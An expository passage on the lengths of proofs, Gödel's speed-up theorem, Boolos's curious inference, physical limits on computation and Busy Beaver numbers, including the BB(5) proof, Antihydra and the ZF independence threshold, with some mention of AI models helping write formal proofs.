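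PA cannot prove G, but it can prove L. Only finitely many texts have fewer than 10^100 symbols, so a proof in PA can check them one at a time and show that none is a proof of L. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, there are about 20^(10^100) texts to check. A method that the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák published in 1986 gives a much shorter proof. It defines truth for sentences up to a certain length and uses the definition to deal with all short proofs together. The shortest proof of L therefore has at least 10^100 symbols and at most a fixed power of that number, an upper bound given in Buss (2021), *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*.

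Adding Con(PA) as an axiom makes this enormous proof unnecessary. The argument two paragraphs above shows that L is true if PA is consistent, and a formal version would be short enough for a person to read. Replacing 10^100 with 10^200 would lengthen that version by a few symbols, while the shortest proof in PA would grow by a factor of at least 10^100.

If PA is consistent, it can prove the statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer" for every particular n. Friedman and Pudlák found that this proof must have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some fixed positive number. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this bound. If PA could prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, it could prove each particular case by substituting a value for n, and the length of the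 proof would grow only as fast as the number of digits in n. For large n, that is less than n^ε, so PA cannot prove Con(PA) if it is consistent.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936, Gödel announced a general result of this kind about a series of systems that begins with PA. The second system can also quantify over sets of whole numbers, the third over sets of such sets, and so on. For any computable function f and any chosen system in the series, some statements have a proof of k steps in the next system, although every proof in the chosen system takes more than f(k) steps. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, quotes Gödel's remark that moving to the stronger logic shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

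Gödel gave no proof of the claim. Others later proved versions that count symbols rather than steps, which are easier to handle because a single step can contain an enormous formula. According to Buss, earlier proofs that counted steps covered only languages more restricted than the usual one with addition and multiplication. Buss's 1994 paper, *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, contains the first publicly known proof of the claim for ordinary arithmetic.

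Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding a single axiom the old system cannot prove is enough to shorten some proofs beyond any computable bound. Pudlák (1998) gives their short argument in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let C be the new axiom, for example Con(PA), and let B be any sentence. In PA plus C, the sentence "C or B" has a very short proof, because it follows from C in one step. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer proofs in PA could be than proofs in PA plus C. A program could then decide whether PA proves "C or B" by checking every PA proof up to that limit. But PA proves "C or B" exactly when PA plus not-C proves B, so the program would also decide which sentences PA plus not-C proves. That system is consistent, because PA cannot prove C, so Church's theorem rules out such a program.

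A new system can greatly shorten proofs even if it proves nothing new about the old system's objects. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds "classes", collections that may be too large to be sets, and it proves the same theorems about sets as ZFC. Pudlák considers the statement that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has t or fewer symbols, where t is a tower of n twos (2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on). The shortest proof of this statement in Gödel–Bernays set theory has length at most a fixed power of n, while the shortest in ZFC has length at least t^ε for some fixed ε > 0.

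Not every richer vocabulary helps this much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that Caldon and Ignjatović started with a very weak system of arithmetic and found that allowing induction on a wider class of formulas shortened some proofs super-exponentially. Two systems that also allow reasoning about sets of numbers brought no significant further improvement.

### An inference that needs the right concept

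The philosopher George Boolos published a vivid example in 1987 under the title "A Curious Inference". It concerns a function f of two positive whole numbers and an unspecified property D. There are five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion that f(5, 5) has the property D looks obvious, since 1 has D and D passes from each number to the next. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). In the first row of the function, f(1, x) is 2x. The second row gives powers of two, and the third gives towers of twos, with f(3, 4) = 65,536. In the fourth row, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

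In first-order logic, "for all" ranges only over individual objects, in this case numbers. The five premises don't include a principle of induction, so a first-order proof has to work towards f(5, 5) by using premise 5 repeatedly. Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's comment that writing down such a derivation is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

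In second-order logic, "for all" can also range over properties or sets of numbers, and a proof then takes about a page. A set is called inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The main task is to show that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N.

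The proof is by induction on the rows. In the first row, f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N, and each later value is 2 more than the one before, so every value is in N. Suppose every value in row n is in N. Row n + 1 also begins with 2, and by premise 3 each later value is the value of row n at a number already known to be in N, so every value in row n + 1 is in N. Every value of f is therefore in N, including f(5, 5). By premises 4 and 5, the numbers with property D form an inductive set, so they include everything in N, and f(5, 5) has property D.

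Ketland broke an argument of this kind into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified each quickly. ZFC is a first-order system, but it can support the same kind of argument because its axioms provide sets. First-order logic with only Boolos's five premises has nothing comparable. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that intermediate lemmas would not help, because the necessary lemma is about properties in general and the language cannot express it.

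In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested whether automated provers, which are search programs for logic and not language models, could find the short proof themselves. The provers could not solve the problem from the premises alone. When the researchers added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is in the smallest inductive set", several provers found a short proof, including lemmas that Boolos had supplied by hand. A single combined definition was also enough, and with a version of it the prover E finished in a few milliseconds.

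The experiment separates two parts of mathematical skill unusually clearly: finding the right concept and searching for a proof. Once the provers had the definition, fast search found a proof, but without it no physically possible speed would have been enough to produce a first-order proof. The provers could in principle have guessed the definition, and Benzmüller and colleagues thought full automation was within reach. The 2026 teaching paper still describes a person supplying the definition.

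Less extreme cases occur in everyday reasoning. In a 2005 paper, Ketland considered 100 people who each live in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street. At least two of them must share a house, as anyone can see by comparing the numbers. The inference is also valid in pure first-order logic, which can express "there are exactly 100 people" using a hundred variables instead of numbers. Ketland estimated that the shortest such derivation would probably have more than 10^8 symbols. Boolos concluded from his own example that no standard first-order system can satisfactorily model how people recognise that an inference is valid.

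### Does any of this apply to problems people care about?

Mathematicians often shorten proofs without changing their axioms. Calude and Staiger mention the theorem that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Paolo Ruffini's proof was about 500 pages long, and Niels Henrik Abel later proved the theorem in nine. This shows that better ideas can save a great deal of work, but not that the theorem would have been out of reach without them.

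There is much less evidence that problems of independent interest have no short proof at all. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. He thought that proving the four colour theorem has no short proof in ZF was a very distant goal. He also found the speed-up theorems "rather disturbing" for this project, because even if somebody proved that a famous conjecture had no feasible proof in ZF, adding an axiom as simple as Con(ZF) might make a short proof possible.

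Friedman found a more natural example for PA, about trees (branching diagrams with a root). For some n, every sequence of n trees whose k-th tree has at most k + 10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. PA can prove this, but the length of any such proof is at least a tower of 1,000 twos. Arithmetic with sets of numbers has a short proof. Like the Paris–Harrington theorem, this example shows how much mathematicians gain from working with sets, but not that their present axioms hold them back.

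Short proofs can be hard to find too. The P versus NP problem, which Gödel anticipated in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, is in effect the question of whether a machine could always find a proof of n symbols, if one exists, in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n.

### How much can the universe compute?

All these results allow a reasoner any finite amount of time and paper, but a physical reasoner has limits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd (2002) estimated these limits from basic physics. Margolus and Levitin had proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to all the matter within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. If the density of matter is ρ, the speed of light c and the age of the universe t, the total number of operations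 since then is roughly ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With a density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, this gives at most 10^120 operations.

Lloyd estimated the available memory from the maximum entropy of the same matter and obtained 10^90 bits. Gravity might raise this to 10^120 bits, but he cautioned that a reliable figure requires a complete quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, his deliberately high estimate for all the computers built by about 2001 was 2 × 10^31 operations and 10^21 bits.

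Even with all the computation available in the universe, a search through every possible text would reach only short proofs. Suppose the alphabet has twenty symbols and checking a text takes one operation, far fewer than it really would. There are about 10^120 texts of up to 92 symbols, and checking them would use up all the available operations. The search would therefore end at about three times the length of the 31-symbol proof that 1 + 1 = 2. A million such universes would extend it by fewer than five symbols. Every longer proof found so far came from a better method than trying texts in order.

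Some proofs are too long to produce, whatever method is used to find them. The proof of L has 10^100 symbols, which would not fit into 10^90 bits. It might just be possible to produce it if gravity can store information, or if the reasoner erases each part after use. Changing L's number to 10^200 rules out both possibilities, since writing a symbol takes at least one operation. Boolos's first-order derivation is so much longer that no plausible correction to Lloyd's figures would make it possible to produce.

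Lloyd's figures cover only the past. In his formula the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old could have performed a hundred times as many. Even if the formula held until the universe was 10^100 times its present age, the total would be 10^320, which is still negligible beside a tower of six twos. An unlimited future with unlimited usable energy would remove the limit on operations, but Lloyd's estimate doesn't establish that such a future is possible.

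A reasoner with finite computing resources can write out only finitely many theorems. With 10^120 operations, the limit is 10^120 theorems, even at one operation each. The number of candidates is vastly larger, since 10^90 bits can hold any of 2^(10^90) different texts. Two reasoners with the same computer could therefore reach very different sets of theorems, depending on which definitions and lemmas they thought of.

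New axioms also change which theorems have proofs short enough to write out. PA plus Con(PA) has a short proof of L, even with 10^200 in place of 10^100, though accepting that proof requires trusting the added axiom. The same construction then produces "this sentence has no proof in PA plus Con(PA) shorter than 10^200 symbols". If the new system is consistent, this sentence is true and provable there, but no physical reasoner limited to Lloyd's 10^120 operations could write out a proof without adopting another axiom.

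## How hard are Busy Beaver values, and how many are known?

Logicians designed the sentence L so that its proof in PA would be enormous, but hard questions can also arise from very small computer programs that nobody designed to raise them. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game in which you start every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, on a tape of 0s and find the one that runs longest before it halts. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps that machine takes. Machines that run forever don't count, so finding BB(n) requires working out which machines those are.

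### A machine that stops after six steps

It is easy to show that BB(1) = 1. A one-state machine reads a 0 on its first step. If the table's entry for 0 is "halt", the machine stops after one step, because the halting step counts. Otherwise it moves to another square, which also holds a 0, and does the same thing forever.

With two states, A and B, the table has four entries. Each entry either halts or gives one of eight instructions (write 0 or 1, move left or right, go to A or B), so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible tables. One of the best has these entries:

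- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, go to B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to A.
- In state B, reading 1: halt.

On a blank tape it runs as follows.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Action | 1s on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | write 1, move right | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | write 1, move left | 2 |
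| 3 | A | 1 | write 1, move left | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | write 1, move left | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | write 1, move right | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halt | 4 |

Every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or never halts, so BB(2) = 6. Mathematicians know three more values: BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes some discouraging earlier forecasts. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of BB(4)'s value in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

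### Faster than any formula

No program can calculate BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine that is still running on a blank tape after BB(n) steps will never halt.

A direct construction shows more: BB eventually overtakes every function that a program can calculate, and stays ahead. Let f be such a function. We can assume that f never decreases, by replacing f(n) if necessary with the largest of f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). Now build a machine in three parts:

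1. The first part has n states and writes n 1s, one per state.
2. The second part doubles this block to 2n 1s. It has a fixed number of states, c, whatever n is.
3. The third part calculates f(2n) and writes that many 1s, one at a time. It also has a fixed number of states, k.

The whole machine has n + c + k states. It halts after more than f(2n) steps, because it writes at most one symbol per step. When n is at least c + k, 2n is at least n + c + k, so the machine runs for more than f(n + c + k) steps. Therefore BB(m) is greater than f(m) for every m of at least 2(c + k).

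BB eventually outgrows exponentials, towers of exponentials, and the function in Boolos's curious inference, because a program can calculate all of them. The proof doesn't show how soon BB overtakes them, and its first four values are small and give little sign of this growth.

### The proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870

The search for BB(5) began in earnest in 1983 with a two-day competition at the University of Dortmund, where the winning machine ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody found a longer halting run in the next thirty years, but that did not rule one out. To prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

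In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge, an online collaboration with this aim. Hundreds of people took part. Most had no academic position, and some remained anonymous. Blanchard and colleagues, who wrote up the result, say their proof has three parts: a list of machines, programs that settle most of them automatically, and individual proofs for the rest.

There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables with five states. The proof avoids checking most of them by filling in a table only as the machine reaches each missing entry. It starts with an empty table and a blank tape, so the first missing entry is the one for state A reading 0. This entry can write either symbol, and the machine can stay in A or go to a new state, which can be called B. The proof only has to consider moves to the right, since a machine that starts to the left is a mirror image of one that starts to the right.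 That leaves four choices for the first entry. If the machine stays in A, it moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries, so the proof can discard all 21⁹, or about 794 billion, tables with that first entry. If the machine goes to B, the proof considers the possible choices for the next missing entry when the machine reaches it. The complete list produced this way contains 181,385,789 machines.

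A decider is a program that tries to determine whether a machine halts, but may stop without an answer. The simplest deciders run the machine until it halts or visibly repeats itself. Most of the others look for a collection of configurations (the tape, the position on it and the current state). The collection must include the starting configuration, and one step from any member must lead to a configuration that is also in the collection. If no configuration in the collection is about to halt, the machine never halts. The collection can include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes it much easier to describe than the machine's exact history. A method of this kind, adapted from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003 under the name Skelet, settled more than 99.87% of the machines that don't simply loop.

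No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each required its own proof. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then loops forever. Skelet #10 counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. Skelet #17 counts in a disguised version of Gray code, a form of binary that changes one digit at a time. Xu (2024) translated its behaviour into rules for changing a list of whole numbers and used them to prove, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, that it never halts. Members of the collaboration considered #1 and #17 the two hardest cases.

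Brady completed his proof for four states by inspecting long printouts and satisfying himself that none of the remaining machines would stop. The proof for five states requires no such judgement. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys released a version written entirely in Coq. It proves that the deciders are correct, and then Coq itself runs them on all 181,385,789 machines. This took about 13 hours on a laptop at first, and later about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121-line file containing the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

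The result now also has a proof in Lean, so a fault in Coq alone could no longer undermine it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the monthly bulletin on the collaboration's wiki, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate the Coq proof. By 14 July 2026 he had translated everything except the arguments for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. He finished #17 on 16 July and #1 on 25 July. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proof did not use AI.

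### How large is BB(6)?

Six-state machines can run far longer than five-state ones. In June 2025 mxdys found one that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The rightmost part of the bound, 10↑↑8, is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, and the second tower's value is the height of a third. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page gives a more exact figure ending in 8.10, which places the first tower's height between eight and nine tens.

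The record for six-state machines grew slowly for decades and then very quickly. The longest known run was 436 steps in 1964, and in 2010 the number of steps had 36,535 digits. In 2022 the record passed a tower of fifteen tens. In June 2025 it reached a tower of more than eleven million tens, and the present champion replaced that record later the same month.

No computer could simulate such a run one step at a time, because Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could have performed only 10^120 operations so far. Researchers instead prove rules that replace a huge number of steps with one calculation. For the 2022 champion, a simulator had to apply such rules fifteen times in a row. This produced numbers far too large to write down, but the simulator still had to find their remainders when divided by 3.

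For the same reason, a proof of BB(6) would not give anyone a practical way to test machines by running them. Knowing BB(6) would mean having a champion and a proof that every other six-state machine either halts no later or never halts. The list of machines to consider, compiled the same way as for five states, contains about 33 billion. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever complete the proof. The prediction is partly a joke about Radó and Brady, whose forecasts failed, but neither of them could point to a machine like Antihydra.

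### Antihydra

Antihydra is a six-state machine whose chaotic behaviour mxdys reported in June 2024. Soon afterwards, a contributor called Racheline found simple rules that describe it. At regular points in its run, the tape holds two blocks of 1s with a single 0 between them. If the second block's length is even, the machine adds two 1s to the first block. If it is odd, the machine removes a 1 from the first block, or halts if that block is empty. Unless the machine halts, the second block grows by roughly half.

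BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* page reduces this to a program of a few lines. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter, and if it is odd, subtract 1. Then add half the number to itself, rounding the half down. The program stops if the counter ever reaches −1. These are the first ten terms:

| Term | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
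| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Antihydra therefore halts exactly if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd terms as even ones.

This looks extremely unlikely. No one has found a pattern in which terms are odd, so suppose each is odd or even with equal probability, like the toss of a coin. The counter then rises by half a unit per term on average. Let p be the probability that it ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time it falls there at once. The other half of the time it rises by 2, and must then fall by 3, which has probability p³. This gives

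p = 1/2 + p³/2.

The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618. Because the counter tends to rise, the smaller solution is the right one. A counter at c has to fall c + 1 levels to reach −1, so the probability that it ever does is 0.618 to the power c + 1. Researchers have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ terms, about 275 billion, and by then the counter was above 2³⁷. Under this model, the probability that Antihydra will ever halt is less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

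John Conway called a conclusion like this "probvious", meaning probabilistically obvious. The argument for it is not a proof, because the sequence is deterministic and a hidden regularity could in principle make almost all the later terms odd. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models have given a probability of 1 that certain machines would halt, even though other people had proved that they never do.

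An actual proof would have to constrain which terms are odd. Subtracting 1 from the n-th term gives K × (3/2)^n rounded down, for some constant K. Whether the result is odd or even depends on where a constant multiple of (3/2)^n falls between whole numbers. A closely related question about these powers, posed by Kurt Mahler, remains open. A proof that half the terms are even in the long run would be a major advance, but not quite enough. It would also have to limit how long a stretch with too many odd terms could last, because the counter might otherwise reach −1 before the long-run balance made up for it.

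The sequence also resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Conway proved in 1972 that for a wider class of rules like this, no program can decide in every case whether a starting number ever reaches 1. Like Turing's theorem on halting, this does not rule out a proof that settles Antihydra specifically. Still, Brubaker writes in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that the resemblance to Collatz is why researchers do not expect to determine BB(6) soon.

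A Cryptid is a machine, like Antihydra, whose halting researchers can restate as a mathematical problem that looks very hard. Some Cryptids probably halt, including one named Lucy's Moonlight. Another has an estimated two-in-five chance of halting.

Researchers disagree about which machines count as Cryptids. One six-state machine corresponds to a puzzle about two numbers, a and b, that begin at 1 and 2. If a is at least b, replace them with a − b and 4b + 2. Otherwise, replace them with 2a + 1 and b − a. This gives the pairs (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18) and so on, and the machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. Blanchard and colleagues listed it as a Cryptid in 2025. As of August 2026, the collaboration did not list it as one, because nobody had connected the puzzle to a problem already known to be hard. The puzzle may be unsolved only because few people have tried it.

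### How many machines remain?

The collaboration measures its progress on BB(6) by the number of holdouts. There were 1,458,704 in a list from May 2023, and mxdys now maintains the main list. These are some of the counts that BusyBeaverWiki gives for the past year:

| Date of list | Six-state holdouts |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | 1,416 |
| 28 February 2026 | 1,214 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,094 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
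| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

If researchers have shown that two machines either both halt or both run forever, all six figures count only one of them. Without this convention, the October figure would be 1,303. The oldest lists did not merge machines in this way, so their counts are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Merging can also shorten a list without settling whether any particular machine halts. It accounts for nearly all of the fall from 1,161 to 1,104 in April 2026, but that fall is a small part of the year's total reduction of 808.

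The list lost 391 machines in the two months after August 2026, nearly as many as the 417 it lost in the previous nine. In the last weeks of November 2025, people were still solving machines with methods they had designed themselves. The BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) issue for that month attributes 88 of the 118 machines solved between two lists to a new decider by mxdys, and the other 30 to individual proofs.

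Large language models had begun to contribute noticeably by August 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August reports that in the middle of that month mxdys used one to produce proofs for 20 machines, two of which had been fully checked when the issue appeared. The model had also written 32 other proofs in Rocq and helped find settings that let existing deciders handle ten more machines. The September issue of *TMBR* names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's progress. It does not separate the machines solved by people from those solved by AI, and in practice their work overlaps, since a person usually chooses the machine, directs the model and runs the result through a proof checker.

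AI has contributed more to some related problems. For machines with two states and five symbols, the official list had 59 holdouts in October 2026. An unofficial list had 37 because it accepted 22 Lean proofs, produced by OpenAI's GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle, that still needed independent verification. In August a contributor called carrino used Claude to complete a proof about a variant of the Busy Beaver problem in which the goal is to find how long a machine can run before it uses one of its states for the last time. For four states the maximum is 32,779,478 steps.

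Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AI a different task, which was to find out what a holdout does, even if they couldn't settle whether it halts. Their system first runs a machine for five million steps and looks for recurring arrangements of blocks on the tape. Google's model Gemini then guesses a rule for how the lengths of the blocks change and writes it as a short program, so that the system can test it against the recorded run.

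A recorded run may never show the most important case. In the researchers' example, Antihydra, the first guess at the machine's rules has no rule for halting because the run never comes near it. The system therefore lets Gemini run the machine on any tape it chooses. Starting with an empty first block and an odd second block reveals the missing rule. Once a set of rules predicts every observation, Gemini writes an informal proof and then a formal one in Lean.

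The system found and proved rules for eleven previously unanalysed machines among the 1,094 holdouts on the June list. All eleven have Collatz-like behaviour, and Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call them Cryptids, using a broader definition than the collaboration does. They settled none of the eleven, so the list is no shorter, but whether each machine halts is now a question in arithmetic, as it has been for Antihydra since 2024.

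The shrinking list is good evidence that better tools and more capable reasoners can settle more machines. It is much weaker evidence about when anyone will know BB(6), because the machines settled first are generally the easier ones. Even if all 608 machines except Antihydra were settled, BB(6) would still be unknown.

### Famous problems as small machines

Antihydra emerged from a list of all possible machines, but programmers can also build a machine for a specific problem. For Goldbach's conjecture, the machine tests even numbers greater than 2 in order and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Programmers have built such a machine with 25 states, and a proof in Lean confirms that it works as intended. Proving the value of BB(25) would therefore require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

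Some open problems need even fewer states. Paul Erdős conjectured that every power of two above 2⁸ = 256 has at least one digit 2 in base three; 256 itself is 100111. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) presents a 15-state machine that checks these higher powers in turn and halts if it finds a counterexample.

The Riemann hypothesis is less obviously suitable, because it concerns the points at which a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and no machine can inspect all of those directly. Mathematicians have found equivalent statements about whole numbers. Mishra and Sarkar (2026), in *A finite arithmetic form of Robin's inequality*, describe one due to Guy Robin. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

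σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

for every n above 5,040, where ln is the natural logarithm and γ is a constant of about 0.577. At 5,040 itself the inequality narrowly fails, since the left side is 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. A single larger failure would refute the Riemann hypothesis, so a program could look for one.

Logarithms are awkward for a tiny machine, so programmers have preferred criteria for the Riemann hypothesis that involve only whole numbers and fractions. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) uses one in a machine with 5,372 states. Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 744 that year. On 23 September 2026, Joseph Shunia published a preprint with a 120-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. It held the record for a few weeks at most, since BusyBeaverWiki lists a 95-state machine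 that appeared on Google DeepMind's GitHub page in October.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 implies that all of these machines run forever. Mathematicians therefore know that this 95-state machine never halts, but they still don't know whether Antihydra, which has six states, ever does. The number of states reflects how briefly a question can be stated, and is a poor guide to how hard a particular machine is to settle. Proving the value of BB(95) would require settling both machines, along with every other question that a 95-state machine can encode. Some slightly larger machines search for a contradiction in ZF, and if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that they run forever.

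## When do the standard axioms stop settling Busy Beaver values?

A Turing machine with some fixed number of states, k, can search mechanically for a contradiction in ZF. It uses a proof checker to list the theorems of ZF and halts if 0 = 1 ever appears. Because it starts on a blank tape, its transition table has to contain everything it needs, including the axioms of ZF and the rules of inference.

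An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so this machine runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent. ZF can prove this equivalence. If ZF could also prove that the machine runs forever, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

ZF cannot prove the value of BB(k) either. Suppose it proved that BB(k) = m for some particular number m. ZF could also prove that the machine is still running after m steps, by calculating those steps. A k-state machine that runs for more than m steps never halts, so ZF would again have proved its own consistency. The same argument works for k + 1 states, k + 2 states and so on, because we can add states that the machine never uses, so ZF cannot prove any later value.

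ZF could be consistent and still prove, falsely, that the machine halts. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains in an appendix that the numbers a system describes may include "nonstandard" ones, larger than any number reachable by counting, and the system may imply that a machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps. Ruling this out requires a slightly stronger assumption, such as 1-consistency. The argument about BB(k) needs only consistency, because m is an ordinary number.

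### Why every system has a threshold

Other formal systems have the same limitation. Call a system sound if everything it proves about whole numbers is true. Michel (2004), in *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, uses only the halting problem to show that every sound system T leaves some Busy Beaver value unproved. Suppose T could prove, for every machine that runs forever, that it does. Then one could find out whether any given machine halts by alternately running it for a few steps and listing a few theorems of T, until either the machine halted or the theorem "this machine never halts" appeared. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some machine runs forever but T cannot prove that it does.

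Michel also describes such a machine. It lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds one stating that the machine itself never halts. Halting would make that theorem false, so a sound T never proves it, and the machine runs forever.

In a comment on Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Harvey Friedman noted that ZF can prove the value of BB(n) if and only if, for each n-state machine that never halts, it can prove that the machine never halts. ZF can already prove that each halting machine halts, because the proof only has to trace the machine's steps to the last one. If ZF can settle every machine with n states, it can also settle every smaller one. ZF can therefore prove the value of BB(n) for every n below some threshold and for none at or above it.

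The threshold for ZF does not depend on what anybody knows. By contrast, the number of states needed to test Goldbach's conjecture would drop to one if somebody proved the conjecture, since a one-state machine that loops forever would then be equivalent to it. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't change the ZF threshold, because ZF can prove that a machine never halts whenever ZFC can.

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest n for which ZF cannot settle BB(n) lies between 6 and 215. It is at least 6 because mathematicians have proved the value of BB(5). They did so in Rocq, a proof assistant whose rules are stronger than ZF, but the proof uses nothing that ZF cannot handle. The upper bound is 215 because the smallest known machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF has 215 states.

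### From millions of states to 432

Friedman discussed building consistency statements into Turing machines in 2004. In 2012 Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz wrote down a polynomial equation that has a solution only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. In 2016 Adam Yedidia, an MIT student supervised by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, built the first reasonably small Turing machine of the kind Friedman had discussed. Aaronson estimated in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a machine searching directly for a contradiction would have needed millions of states.

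Yedidia's machine had 7,918 states when Aaronson announced it and 7,910 in the published paper. It searches for a counterexample to a statement of Friedman's about graphs, rather than for contradictions. This saves states because the graph search is much easier to program than logic and set theory together.

Yedidia also had the machine write a compact program on its tape and run it with an interpreter, instead of translating the whole program directly into states. The interpreter takes about 4,000 states however long the program is, and this approach cut the total by roughly a factor of ten. Writing the program on the tape would normally take one state per bit, but each entry in the machine's table also specifies which state comes next. In a machine with 4,096 states, that choice alone can encode 12 bits. Storing the program's bits this way reduced the number of states by up to another factor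 of five.

Yedidia and Aaronson ran their machine for about a day without seeing it halt, but this is no evidence that ZFC is consistent, because small machines like this are extremely slow. A machine built with the same tools to test whether every perfect square is less than 5 took over an hour to reach the counterexample 3² = 9.

More seriously, Friedman has not published a proof that his statement is independent of ZFC, and the 7,910-state machine is known to run forever only if certain large cardinal axioms are consistent. Stefan O'Rear removed both problems later in 2016 by returning to a direct search for contradictions. His compiler, which he describes in *metamath-turing-machines*, stores data in a few counters and compresses large programs with decision diagrams, which let identical branches share states. He reduced the machine to 1,919 states and then to 748.

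O'Rear also left out one of ZF's axioms, the one that forbids endless chains of sets in which each is a member of the one before. Ligocki and House, two Busy Beaver researchers, explain that the smaller system is consistent exactly if ZF is. Even without the axiom, one can define the collection of sets built up in stages from the empty set, and all the axioms of ZF hold in that collection. Anyone who found a contradiction in ZF could therefore rewrite each line of the proof to refer only to those sets and get a contradiction in the smaller system. A similar translation into Gödel's constructible sets shows that adding the axiom of choice to ZF cannot introduce a contradiction.

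Later programmers reduced the number of states further. BusyBeaverWiki lists these records:

| Date | States | Found by | Proof in Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 2016 | 1,919 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
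| 12 July 2025 | 588 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
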